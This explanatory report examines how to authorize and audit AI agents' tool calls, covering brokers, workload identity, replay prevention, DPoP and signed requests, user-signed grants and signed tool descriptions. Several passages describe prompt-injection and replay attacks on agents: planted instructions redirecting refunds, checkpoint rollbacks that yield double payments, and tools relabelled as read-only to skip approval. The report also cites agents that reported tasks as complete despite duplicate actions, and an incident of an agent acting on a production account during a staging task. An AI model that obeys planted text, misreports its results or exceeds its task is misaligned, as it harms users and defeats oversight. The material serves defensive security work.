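A broker is one of several places to put a check outside the model. Surapani and colleagues describe others, from a filter beside the model to the permission system of the service that receives the call. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but an agent may find a way around it. The receiving service is much harder to avoid, but often the only information it has is whose credential was used. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

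A broker is effective only if every request to the tool has to go through it. At PocketOS, a broker would have made no difference if Railway still accepted ordinary tokens, because the agent's direct request would have bypassed it.

Checks outside the model can also have bugs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* presents ScopeGate, a program that checks tool calls and can enforce a maximum payment. An early version rejected only amounts greater than the limit, so it let through the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything. The current version accepts only a finite number within the permitted range.

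### Stealing the identity along with the token

To bind a token to a sub-agent, the broker needs a way to recognise the sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi use *workload identity*, which identifies a piece of running software by where and how it runs. Their design follows SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities.

*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes how SPIRE, the main implementation of the SPIFFE standard, issues an identity. An operator might require a payments service to run on a particular group of machines, under a particular account and from a particular software image. When a program asks for an identity, SPIRE checks these facts with the operating system and the cloud provider. If they match, the program receives a private key and a certificate that lasts one hour by default. Developers therefore don't have to store a long-lived secret in a file where an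 agent might find it.

The certificate identifies the program but gives it no permissions. SPIFFE leaves authorization to other systems, such as the broker.

Dantuluri and Sundi report one test in which a stolen token worked because the attacker had also obtained the sub-agent's workload identity. The broker compares the identity named in the token with the identity the caller proves. Here the two matched, and the broker had no other way to distinguish the thief from the sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a stated assumption of the design and not a flaw, which is fair, but it means the protection against token theft is only as good as the protection of the workload identity.

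An attacker who steals only the key can impersonate the program until the certificate expires. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, showed that an attacker with full administrative control of a machine can obtain the identity of every program SPIRE serves there, though it has not seen this done in a real attack. Running sensitive agents on separate machines would limit the loss.

SPIRE identifies programs by operating system process. If a framework runs the assistant and its sub-agents in one process, they would presumably share an identity, and a token bound to one would work for the others. A company that wants a separate identity for each sub-agent would have to run each one in its own process.

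An attacker who uses planted text doesn't need to steal an identity, because the hijacked model is already running in the legitimate program. The broker can then only enforce the limits of the task.

### A harmful action inside the task

Dantuluri and Sundi say their broker blocks the confused deputy, which they describe as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker can block an unintended use that falls outside the delegated task, but not a harmful action that the task permits.

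Suppose the assistant gives a sub-agent permission to issue one refund, and a planted instruction changes the recipient. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks the tool and the resource, so it would approve a refund to the attacker unless the token also named the correct recipient. This refund might be one of the 1.5 actions a compromised sub-agent could still perform.

An attacker may also do harm by combining permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Muruaga's system tracks what an agent has done in a session and refuses prohibited combinations. It also compares each action with a task description fixed at the start.

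Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model follows the attacker's instructions. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used, the system stopped all attacks that send data out, which had succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. Comparing the agent's actions with its task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks classed as manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

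The system also reduced agents' task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga explicitly excludes the refund problem, because the system does not check the details of each call or whether a single permitted action is the right one.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks where a tool's sensitive inputs come from. For each tool, a developer lists these inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, and marks which sources may supply them. The user's request is a trusted source and the text of an email is not, so the system rejects a payment if the recipient's account number appears only in an email. It allows a payment to an account that the user named, even if the same number also appears in the email.

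Suresh and Gao tested the defence with live models on 949 AgentDojo attacks. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. With the newer GPT-5.4, it fell from 33.2% to zero. When there was no attack, the defence reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. This is better evidence than a simulation without a model, but each result comes from a single run, and they have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the defence.

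Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the developers' rules did not cover a sensitive input or an untrusted source. Others were meant only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls cannot catch.

Even complete rules would not solve every case. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to delete whichever of records 4470 and 4471 is the duplicate. Both numbers come from her request, so both are trusted. If the sub-agent relies on a planted note that falsely identifies 4470 as the duplicate, it will delete the wrong record and still pass every check.

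## Repeated execution: one approval, several actions

An agent can also do harm by carrying out the right action twice. Suppose Maria approves one transfer of $500 to Bob, a supplier. Her company's authorization service gives her AI assistant a single-use token, and the bank makes the payment. The bank's reply gets lost, so the assistant can't tell whether the payment went through and requests it again. The authorization service would refuse the first token, which it has marked as used. But it has no record connecting that token to Maria's approval, so it issues a new one, and the bank pays Bob another $500.

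Apart from the names, this example comes from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who call the failure *semantic replay*. The assistant used Maria's approval twice, even though it used each token only once.

### Counting uses of the approval

To prevent this, the authorization service has to keep track of the approval itself. Xu and colleagues define an *authorization instance*, which has three parts:

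- The **action** is the operation with all its details, such as the amount and the recipient, together with the user who authorised it and the account it affects.
- The **confirmation event** is the particular occasion on which the user approved the action.
- The **budget** is the number of times the action may happen, which is one in Maria's case.

The confirmation event distinguishes a repeat from a new order. If Maria owes Bob another $500 next week, she confirms again, which creates a new instance with its own budget. If she double-clicks "approve", the system must record only one confirmation, or one decision would authorize two transfers.

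For a budget of *b*, three counts must stay within the limit:

```
tokens issued        ≤ b
executions admitted  ≤ b
outside effects      ≤ b
```

The system *admits* an execution when it lets the agent call the bank. In the example, all three counts reached two on a budget of one, but the counts can also differ. If two copies of the assistant use one token at the same moment, the system might issue one token but admit two executions. Or the system might admit one execution and the software send the request to the bank twice.

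### Issued, Prepared, Committed

Xu and colleagues built a system called CapLease that keeps a permanent record of each approval in a database. Maria's transfer would go through these steps:

1. The assistant asks for authorization. CapLease looks for a record with the same action and confirmation event. If there isn't one, it creates a record in the state *Issued*. If there is, it returns the existing record, so asking again never adds to the budget.
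2. Before calling the bank, the software changes the record to *Prepared*. The database lets only one caller make this change, so a second copy of the assistant can't also go ahead. CapLease calculates an idempotency key from the record.
3. The software sends the transfer to the bank with the key.
4. The bank returns a receipt containing the same key. CapLease checks it and changes the record to *Committed*.

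An *idempotency key* is a unique value that a client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a retry. If the bank's reply gets lost, the record stays at Prepared, which means the payment may or may not have happened. The assistant's next request finds the same record, and the software calls the bank again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

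With a budget of five, the record has five slots, and each goes through these states once. If the assistant passes the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent draws on the same budget. Maria can cancel a slot while it is Issued, but not once it is Prepared.

The Prepared state is needed because CapLease's database and the bank can't update at the same instant. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a state. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the software acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

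### What the service does with a repeat

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out how a service should respond to a key:

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| New key | Carry out the request |
| Known key, and the first request has finished | Return the original result |
| Known key, and the first request is still running | Return an error indicating a conflict |
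| Known key, but different contents | Refuse the request |

The last rule stops an agent from accidentally using the key for Bob's $500 on a payment to a different supplier. Jena and Dalal also warn that an attacker who guesses another client's key may be able to fetch that client's stored result. They recommend looking up each key together with information about the client, much as MCP servers should look up a session ID together with the user.

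Idempotency keys expire. The payment company Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. The billing service Chargebee recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. An agent that stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday could therefore retry a payment with the same key and still pay twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request.

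### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four possible uncertain outcomes. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of the runs.

The rate was highest after a lost acknowledgement, at 58%. It was 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart. The overall rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the problem isn't confined to one company's models.

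These figures count repeated requests, not double payments. Repeating a request can be reasonable, and Stripe recommends it if the client sends the original key. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counted duplicated actions in 25,930 simulated episodes where agents could usually check whether an earlier action had taken effect. Six leading models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement. They checked first, found that the action had already happened, and did not repeat it.

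Checking whether the first request had taken effect didn't help when that request was still in progress. The agent found nothing and sent the request again, and then both took effect. The same six models caused duplicates in 56% of these episodes. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%, even though the agent had done nothing wrong and received an ordinary success message.

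The wording of the task also affected the duplicate rate. In a comparison of six models, Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, and the rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an agent could resolve by checking. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

A user would rarely learn about a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

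### Who should choose the key

Li then changed the simulated services so that every action that needed an idempotency key could accept one. With no other change, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key with the first request or had changed the key for the retry, for example by appending "-retry1".

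The label on a key can also confuse a model about which key to use. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the role of an agent whose request had timed out and told them that repeating it with the original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no other key. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the original in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so this is a weakness of one model under a few artificial wordings, but a payment system still shouldn't depend on how a key is labelled.

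It is safer for the software around the model to create and store the key, but what the key is based on also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time period. The software sends the same key for its own retries, but the key would be different if Maria's assistant made the request afresh in a later period or if a sub-agent made it. CapLease avoids this by basing the key on the approval record, which stays the same whoever makes the request and whenever they make it.

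### Which controls stopped the second payment

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls in 282 test workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an agent has the authority to take an action. SUDP issues a single-use grant for one specific operation. The table shows how often each type of failure got through:

| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
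|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting uses, with no authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fresh-token column is the relevant one for Maria's transfer. Its results are all 0% or 100% because they follow from the systems' designs. A system that doesn't record how often an agent has used an approval can't refuse the second use. Counting uses isn't enough on its own, because it still lets an unauthorised payment through once.

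SUDP's failure in the table applies mainly where software can sign for the authorizer, which the protocol allows. In the test, SUDP rejected a reused grant but issued a fresh one under the same confirmation. The protocol described in *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) requires the authorizer to sign every grant, so if Maria is the authorizer, a second payment would need a second signature from her. She might still sign again if she assumed that the first payment had failed, so the request should warn her that it may be a repeat.

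### Why an ordinary ledger did as well

CapLease gives the agent's software an authenticated document that lists the action, the budget and the conditions of use. The server ledger, which Xu and colleagues built for comparison, keeps that information on the server and gives the software only a reference to the record. Otherwise the two systems use the same records and rules. In every test of repeated use, including simultaneous requests and recovery after a crash, neither system let an approval exceed its budget.

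This is expected because only the database keeps count and can show whether the bank has already paid. The document's authentication code stops anyone from changing the amount or the budget, but even a genuine document can't show whether a payment has been made. A company that already sends all its agents' requests through one server could get the same protection from a table of approvals that rejects duplicate entries. CapLease's document is useful when separate programs need to inspect the terms of an approval.

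The three state changes added 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software at twelve points in the process. They found no duplicate effects as long as the outside service honoured the key.

### When the service ignores the key

If the bank ignores idempotency keys, CapLease can still limit how many executions it admits, but not how many payments result. Suppose the bank pays Bob and the assistant's computer crashes before the receipt arrives. The record is still at Prepared, so the software calls the bank again, and the bank pays again. CapLease has issued one authorization and admitted one execution, but Bob has received $1,000 in two payments. Xu and colleagues saw duplicates like this when they tested a service that ignored keys.

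Many services may have this problem. Jena and Dalal caution that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless it knows the server does. In Li's original simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects many real services are worse.

The software can instead check whether the payment exists before it retries, which is the main idea behind Mansoor and colleagues' system. They acknowledge that without keys, a duplicate can still occur during a short period. Li proves a stronger result. Suppose the first request times out. The bank may never carry it out, or may carry it out after a long delay, and the agent cannot tell which until the delay ends. Any rule that makes the agent finish the job in the first case must therefore make it pay twice in the second, if the delay is long enough.

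Waiting solves this only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking completed only 84% of episodes without a duplicate, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

Asking a person whether an earlier action took effect can prevent more duplicates than checking a record. In tests where an action had taken effect despite an error, agents that couldn't look up the action usually asked a simulated operator, and duplicates occurred in 13% of episodes. The rate was 28% when agents could search an accurate, up-to-date record, because they relied on a search that couldn't show requests still in progress. The operator always gave the correct answer, which a busy employee might not.

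### When the trusted information is wrong

CapLease relies on other parts of the system for accurate information about each tool and each request. Xu and colleagues introduced one error at a time into 9,584 security tests. With correct information, no unsafe action got through. When they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of unsafe actions got through, and when they labelled outside text as coming from the user, 94.1% did. Leaving out the organisation's policy let through only 1.5%.

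The database would limit a fraudulent payment to one execution, but it cannot detect the fraud. An attacker who can edit a tool's unsigned description could deliberately cause the first of these errors.

CapLease must also recognise the same action when the agent writes it differently, for instance with "500" in one call and "500.00" in the next. Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of equivalent calls. CapLease failed to match 13.9% of the pairs without rules specific to each tool, but only 0.9% with them, and it never confused two calls that had different effects. An agent that used one of the remaining variations could still get a second payment from one approval.

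The database can also lose its record that an approval was used. If an administrator restores it from a backup made before Bob's payment, Maria's approval becomes available again. CapLease's guarantees apply only if this never happens.

### An innocent retry and a deliberate one

Suppose the bank's log contains these two payments:

```
09:00:04  client=maria-assistant  user=maria  PAY $500 to Bob  ref=7f3a
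09:00:41  client=maria-assistant  user=maria  PAY $500 to Bob  ref=c219
```

The second payment may have happened because the network lost the reply to the first request, because Maria owed Bob for two invoices, or because Bob caused it on purpose.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how Bob could do that. Many agents save *checkpoints*, copies of their state that they can return to after a crash. In the demonstration, the agent pays Bob $500 and then contacts a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. Bob's service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of paying. It writes a new transfer request with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a new payment.

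The bank's check for duplicates fails because the repeated request has a new reference number. A conventional program can usually repeat a saved request exactly, but a language model writes the request again and may make up a different reference. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 without one. The tests used a single, fairly small model and a simulated bank, so the 100% rate may not apply elsewhere, but the method doesn't depend on tricking the model. Wu and colleagues carried out a similar attack on a payment workflow in LangGraph, where a hostile receipt service also got two payments from one approval.

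Both requests came from the right assistant, which had permission to pay Bob, so he didn't need a stolen credential or a forged request. An accidental crash at the same moment would have produced the same two lines. The bank can't simply refuse every identical payment, because that would block payment of a genuine second invoice.

A customer can also profit from repeated execution. x402 is a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests with cryptocurrency. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent the same proof of payment to a server repeatedly and, in a live test, received 248 responses for one payment. The blockchain allowed the payment only once, but the server had no record that it had already fulfilled the request. Ordinary retries by a client program or a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can cause the same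 loss even when the customer is honest.

If both requests to pay Bob carry the key from Maria's one approval, the bank pays only once, whether the crash was an accident or an attack. If she has approved a second invoice, that payment has its own key and goes through.

Some replays do leave a sign of bad intent, because the attacker changes the action. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval worked when the server checked only the signature, which was still genuine. When the server also kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

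## Signing a tool call: what the signature covers and what it leaves out

The manager's signature in that test was genuine, but checking it did not tie the approval to one customer's data. What a signature proves depends on which parts of the request it covers. Many tool calls have no signature, even when sent over an encrypted connection.

### Encryption ends at the gateway

Web services use TLS to encrypt each connection between two computers, so outsiders can't read or alter a request in transit. But Maria's request to delete record 4471 may cross several connections. For example, her company might put a gateway in front of the database server to route requests and block attacks. The gateway decrypts the assistant's request, inspects it and sends it on over a new connection. *RFC 9421*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, points out that TLS then can't guarantee that the server receives what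 the assistant sent.

TLS also gives the database company no lasting proof that a request came from the assistant's side. Once the connection is open, both ends protect the data with shared keys, so the company could have made up any message in its own records. A signed request is better evidence because only the assistant's side has the private key.

### DPoP on a read and a delete

The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has clients send every request to a single address by POST, the usual web method for submitting data. The tool's name and arguments go in the body of the request. A header repeats the name, so that gateways can route the request without opening the body. In simplified form, a request to read Maria's record and a request to delete it look like this:

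```
POST  database-server/mcp   tool=read_record    record=4471
POST  database-server/mcp   tool=delete_record  record=4471
```

Suppose the assistant's token permits both, and the assistant uses DPoP, the OAuth extension that Okta's security chief recommended after the Drift thefts. The authorization server tied the token to the assistant's public key when it issued it. The assistant now sends a newly signed proof with each request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, require the proof to contain these fields:

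| Field | Contents | Proof for the read | Proof for the delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti` | Unique ID | 8c1f | 52ae |
| `htm` | Method | POST | POST |
| `htu` | Address | database-server/mcp | database-server/mcp |
| `iat` | Time of creation | 14:02:06 | 14:02:07 |
| `ath` | Hash of the token | b71e | b71e |

(A hash is a short value computed from data. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash.)

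The two proofs differ only in their IDs and times, and neither field depends on what the assistant asked for. An attacker who controls the gateway could hold back the read and send a deletion with the read's proof attached. The database server would find a valid token, the right key, the right method and address, and a recent time, so it would delete the record. The header with the tool's name wouldn't expose the swap, because the proof doesn't cover headers, so the attacker could change that header too.

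Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out of the signature. Gateways and software libraries often change web requests in harmless ways, and a signature that covers more of the request is more likely to fail because of such a change. At many other services, the method and address also identify the requested action more precisely than they do in MCP. A program reads a record with GET and deletes it with DELETE, at an address that includes the record's number, so an attacker couldn't use the proof for a read to delete anything. MCP loses this protection because it sends everything by POST to one address.

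DPoP still limits what the attacker can do at the gateway. If the server accepts each proof only once, the attacker can send at most one altered request for each genuine one, whereas a copied bearer token would work for any number of requests until it expired. Fett and colleagues also allow extra fields in a proof. Developers could add a hash of the body, but both the assistant and the server would have to support it.

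### Signing the body as well

HTTP Message Signatures, the method that Backman and colleagues define, lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. It doesn't sign the body directly. The assistant first computes a hash of the body and puts it in a header called Content-Digest, then includes that header in the signature. For the read, the assistant might sign the following:

```
method          POST
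address         database-server/mcp
authorization   (Maria's token)
content-digest  (hash of "tool=read_record record=4471")
created=14:02:06   expires=14:03:06   nonce=8c1f   keyid=support-agent
```

Suppose the gateway changes 4471 to 4470 in the request body. If it leaves the digest unchanged, the hash the server computes from the body won't match it. If the gateway also replaces the digest, the hash matches but the signature fails, because the assistant signed the old digest and the gateway can't produce a new signature without the assistant's private key. Swapping the read for a deletion fails in the same way. The server has to check both the hash and the signature, since the signature would still verify if an attacker had changed only the body.

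A signature protects only the parts of the request that the developers choose to cover. One that covered only the method and address would be no better than DPoP here. If it left out the authorization header, an attacker could attach somebody else's token to Maria's request. Backman and colleagues therefore require each application to specify which parts the sender must sign, which algorithms it accepts and how the server finds the right key.

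Under MCP's rules, a signature can protect some arguments without a digest. A server can mark an argument, such as the record number, for clients to copy into a header. Any server that processes the body must reject a request whose header and body don't match. If the signature covers that header and the one with the tool's name, an attacker can't change either value. A digest covers every argument, but this method covers only those the developer has marked, which must be text, whole numbers or true-or-false values.

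Even a harmless change to the body means the digest no longer matches. If a gateway reads a tool call and writes it out again with different spacing, the server will reject a genuine request. Either the gateway has to pass the body on unchanged, or the server has to trust the gateway's own signature. A request can carry several signatures, so a gateway that leaves the body unchanged can add its own beside the assistant's for the server to verify both.

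Backman and colleagues also use "signature" for a code computed with a secret that the sender and the receiver share. Such a code detects tampering at the gateway if the gateway doesn't have the secret. It is weak evidence in a dispute between Maria's company and the database company, because either company could have produced it.

### Stopping a second copy

A copy of a signed request carries the same valid signature, so the server needs other checks to stop replay. It can start by refusing any request more than, say, a minute old.

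Copies would still work during that minute, so the server must also store the ID of each request it accepts and reject any request whose ID it has already stored. It can delete an ID after the minute is up, because it will then reject any copy as too old. A server that receives 100 requests a second would have to store about 6,000 IDs at a time, whereas without a time limit it would have to keep every ID forever.

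Catching replays by remembering request IDs is harder when several servers share one address, because an attacker can send the copy to a server that never received the original. Fett and colleagues warn that strict checking may not be feasible unless the servers share their records. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions partly so that any server could handle any request without a shared store, but a company that wanted to catch every replay would still need a shared store of request IDs.

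The client also sets the time in a DPoP proof, so it can make proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine. The employee could then use the bank's systems from outside and bypass its audit controls. To prevent this, the server can require each proof to include a *nonce*, a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the server. The client needs a new unique ID for each proof but may reuse the nonce until the server supplies another.

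These checks catch only copies of a request. An agent that retries a payment after a lost reply signs a new request with a new ID, so preventing a double payment still requires a record of the approval.

### Mutual TLS

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity, but in *mutual TLS* the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The RFC 8705 standard lets an authorization server tie a token to that certificate, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The connection protects each whole request, including the body, so the client doesn't need to sign requests individually.

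On a direct connection from the assistant to the database server, a method based on TLS is stronger than DPoP. Fett and colleagues say such methods protect strongly against both tampering and replay. But if the TLS connection ends at a gateway, the protection ends there too. The database server must then trust the gateway to report which client connected, and an attacker who controls the gateway can report any client. With DPoP, the database server can at least check the assistant's proof itself.

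The table assumes that a gateway decrypts and forwards the request.

| Method | Does a copied token work without the private key? | Can the database server detect an argument changed at the gateway? | Can the database company later prove what the assistant sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS with a bearer token | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual TLS | No | No | No |
| DPoP | No | No | Only that it sent something by POST to that address |
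| HTTP Message Signatures with a body digest | Not if the server ties the token to the signing key | Yes | Yes, if the assistant used a private key |

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements and say mutual TLS and DPoP meet only one of them, binding a token to the program that received it. Developers still need other controls to narrow permissions, revoke access and keep records.

### A signature from Maria

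In all of these methods, the agent's software holds the private key. SUDP, which Yu and colleagues proposed in April 2026, has the user sign instead and keeps the service's credential away from the agent. They cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills (add-on instructions and code).

SUDP adds a program called the *custodian*, which stores the database key in encrypted form. To delete record 4471, the system would go through these steps:

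1. The assistant writes its usual call, with a placeholder where the key would go.
2. The custodian turns the call into a standard description that includes the credential, the method, a hash of the body, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. It sends this to Maria's device with a random value that works once.
3. Maria's device displays the operation. If she approves, her passkey (a private key that her device protects) signs it and helps produce the key that unlocks the stored credential.
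4. The custodian marks the random value as used, checks the signature and unlocks the database key. It makes the call and gives the assistant only the result.

The value Maria signs is:

```
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

Here *o* describes the operation, *r* is a random value, H is a hash function and ‖ joins the pieces together. The label prevents a signature made for this purpose from working for another. If an attacker changes 4471 to 4470 after Maria approves, H(*o*) changes, so the custodian computes a different β and the signature fails. If the attacker sends the same grant again, the custodian finds that *r* has already been used.

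A hijacked assistant can propose a deletion but can't approve it, which is much safer than letting an agent sign its own calls. The custodian could also keep Maria's signature as evidence that her passkey was used to sign that exact operation. The database would have no such evidence, because it receives an ordinary request with an ordinary key.

The protection fails if the description omits something important. For example, if it includes the record number but not the database name, Maria might approve a deletion in the test database and the assistant might direct it to the live one. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the description is complete, that Maria's device displays it faithfully and that the custodian executes exactly what it describes. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is making a call can also steal the unlocked credential.

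In tests by Yu and colleagues, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The tests used software in place of a real passkey, so the SUDP figure excludes the longest step, when Maria reads and approves the request. They list the burden of approval under realistic workloads as an open question.

To reduce that burden, SUDP lets a user sign one grant for several listed operations, or a *standing grant* that allows unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. A hijacked agent could then read anything the grant covers without asking Maria again. Even if she reviews each request, the custodian will carry out a harmful one if she approves it.

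### Signed tool descriptions

An agent's software often relies on each tool's description to decide how carefully to treat a call. It might run a tool labelled "read-only" automatically but ask for a person's approval before running one that deletes data. An attacker who can relabel the deletion tool as read-only can avoid the approval step without changing the call itself.

In an August 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues used 74 tool descriptions from AgentDojo, 27 of them for high-risk tools. They changed the label on each high-risk tool to make it appear less dangerous. A system that read unsigned labels accepted all 27 changes, while one that authenticated the descriptions rejected them all.

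These results follow from the designs, since an altered description will always fail a proper authenticity check. A second test was more informative because it also measured false alarms. Xu and colleagues hid each tool inside a generic wrapper, so its name and description revealed little about what it did. Systems that judged tools by name or descriptive text accepted all 27 wrapped high-risk tools. The system with authenticated descriptions rejected all 27 and still accepted the 47 wrapped harmless tools.

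Authentication shows that a tool's description hasn't changed since someone approved it, but the description may have been wrong from the start. That is why CapLease let most unsafe actions through when Xu and colleagues gave it false read-only labels. A dishonest developer can also sign a false description of their own tool. Having a company inspect the tool and sign the description is safer, but the developer may later change what the tool does on the server without changing the description.

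### When the agent signs the attacker's call

If the assistant follows a planted instruction to delete record 4471, its software signs the deletion like any other call. The digest matches, the time is recent and the ID is new, so the database server accepts the request.

Keeping the private key in secure hardware doesn't help, because the assistant's software can still have the hardware sign the call. It wouldn't help against an intruder on Drift's server for the same reason. To stop the deletion, something outside the model would have to check the call before signing it, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks calls before allowing them.

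If the support agent and the billing agent share a signing key, the company has the same problem it had with "crm-prod", because the log will show "sig=verified" but not which agent deleted the record. Each agent needs its own key, and the company needs a reliable list of which key belongs to which agent.

A valid DPoP proof shows that the caller holds the key tied to the token, but it doesn't identify the agent. The client chooses its own key pair, and Fett and colleagues specify that DPoP is not a way to authenticate clients. The server has to learn the agent's name some other way, for example from a token whose issuer verified the agent first.

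### Which systems require signed calls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require clients to sign tool calls. Clients that follow its optional authorization rules send a bearer token with every request. The MCP blog lists six authorization changes in the July 2026 revision, and none adds signing. This matters because MCP is widely used. Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer libraries when the revision came out.

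WorkOS, which sells login software, describes sender-constrained tokens as the recommended hardening for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). But MCP's authorization rules specify the "Bearer" format for tokens, and DPoP, one way to constrain them, uses its own format, so a client and server would have to agree separately to use it. Mutual TLS would be easier to add because it leaves the request unchanged.

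A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets each agent's developers choose which credentials the agent accepts. According to *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a post by the identity software vendor Zitadel, an agent publishes a card listing these credentials, which may be API keys, bearer tokens, OpenID Connect logins or mutual TLS. A developer can therefore require mutual TLS, but an agent that accepts a plain API key also follows the protocol. A2A doesn't define which caller may request which action.

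Some systems outside the agent protocols are stricter. WorkOS reports that the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and that FAPI 2.0, a security standard for open banking, accepts DPoP as one of two ways to bind a token to its holder. Agents that use these services have to comply too. Neither requirement ensures that the signature covers the request body, since a standard DPoP proof leaves it out.

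Amazon's cloud services generally require requests to be signed with AWS Signature Version 4, which Backman and colleagues mention as a source of inspiration. This method uses a secret key that Amazon also has, so the signature authenticates the request to Amazon but is weaker evidence for anyone else.

Websites can also use signatures to recognise visiting agents. One example signature in sysdesign-wiki's *HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421)* covers only the site's address and a header identifying the agent. That may be enough to decide whether to admit the agent, but if the agent then submitted an order, the signature would not cover what it ordered.

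Two proposals would make signing better suited to tool calls. A September draft at the IETF (2025), which publishes the OAuth standards, replaces DPoP's method and address with fields that each protocol defines for its own operations. For MCP, those fields could include the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, which would distinguish reading record 4471 from deleting it. A July draft at the IETF (2026) combines the token and the proof of key possession in one envelope, and lists MCP among its intended protocols. Both are still proposals, so developers who want signed MCP calls today have to agree on their own rules for what to sign.

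## What an investigator can reconstruct afterwards

After an agent does something wrong, an investigator usually starts with the log of the system the agent changed. That log records the identity the system accepted, which may not belong to whoever directed the action. The table compares the accepted identity with whoever directed the action in nine incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations. Entries marked "Inferred" are based on how the system worked, because nobody has published the relevant log.

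| Case | Identity the receiving system would record | Who directed the action | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | The administrator whose email address the caller gave (inferred) | An outsider with the shared secret | Whether the administrator had logged in |
| Salesloft Drift | The Drift application | The intruder, UNC6395 | That someone else held Drift's token |
| oatpp-mcp | The victim's session (inferred) | A stranger reusing the session ID | Who sent each request in the session |
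| PocketOS | The owner of the account token (inferred) | Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor | That an agent sent the request during a staging task |
| Pac-Man repository | The user's GitHub account (inferred) | The stranger who wrote the issue | The text Claude had read |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Cline's npm account | An unidentified thief | Who held the token |
| Asana | The customer who sent the query (inferred) | The same customer, but a bug picked the records | Which company owned the records |
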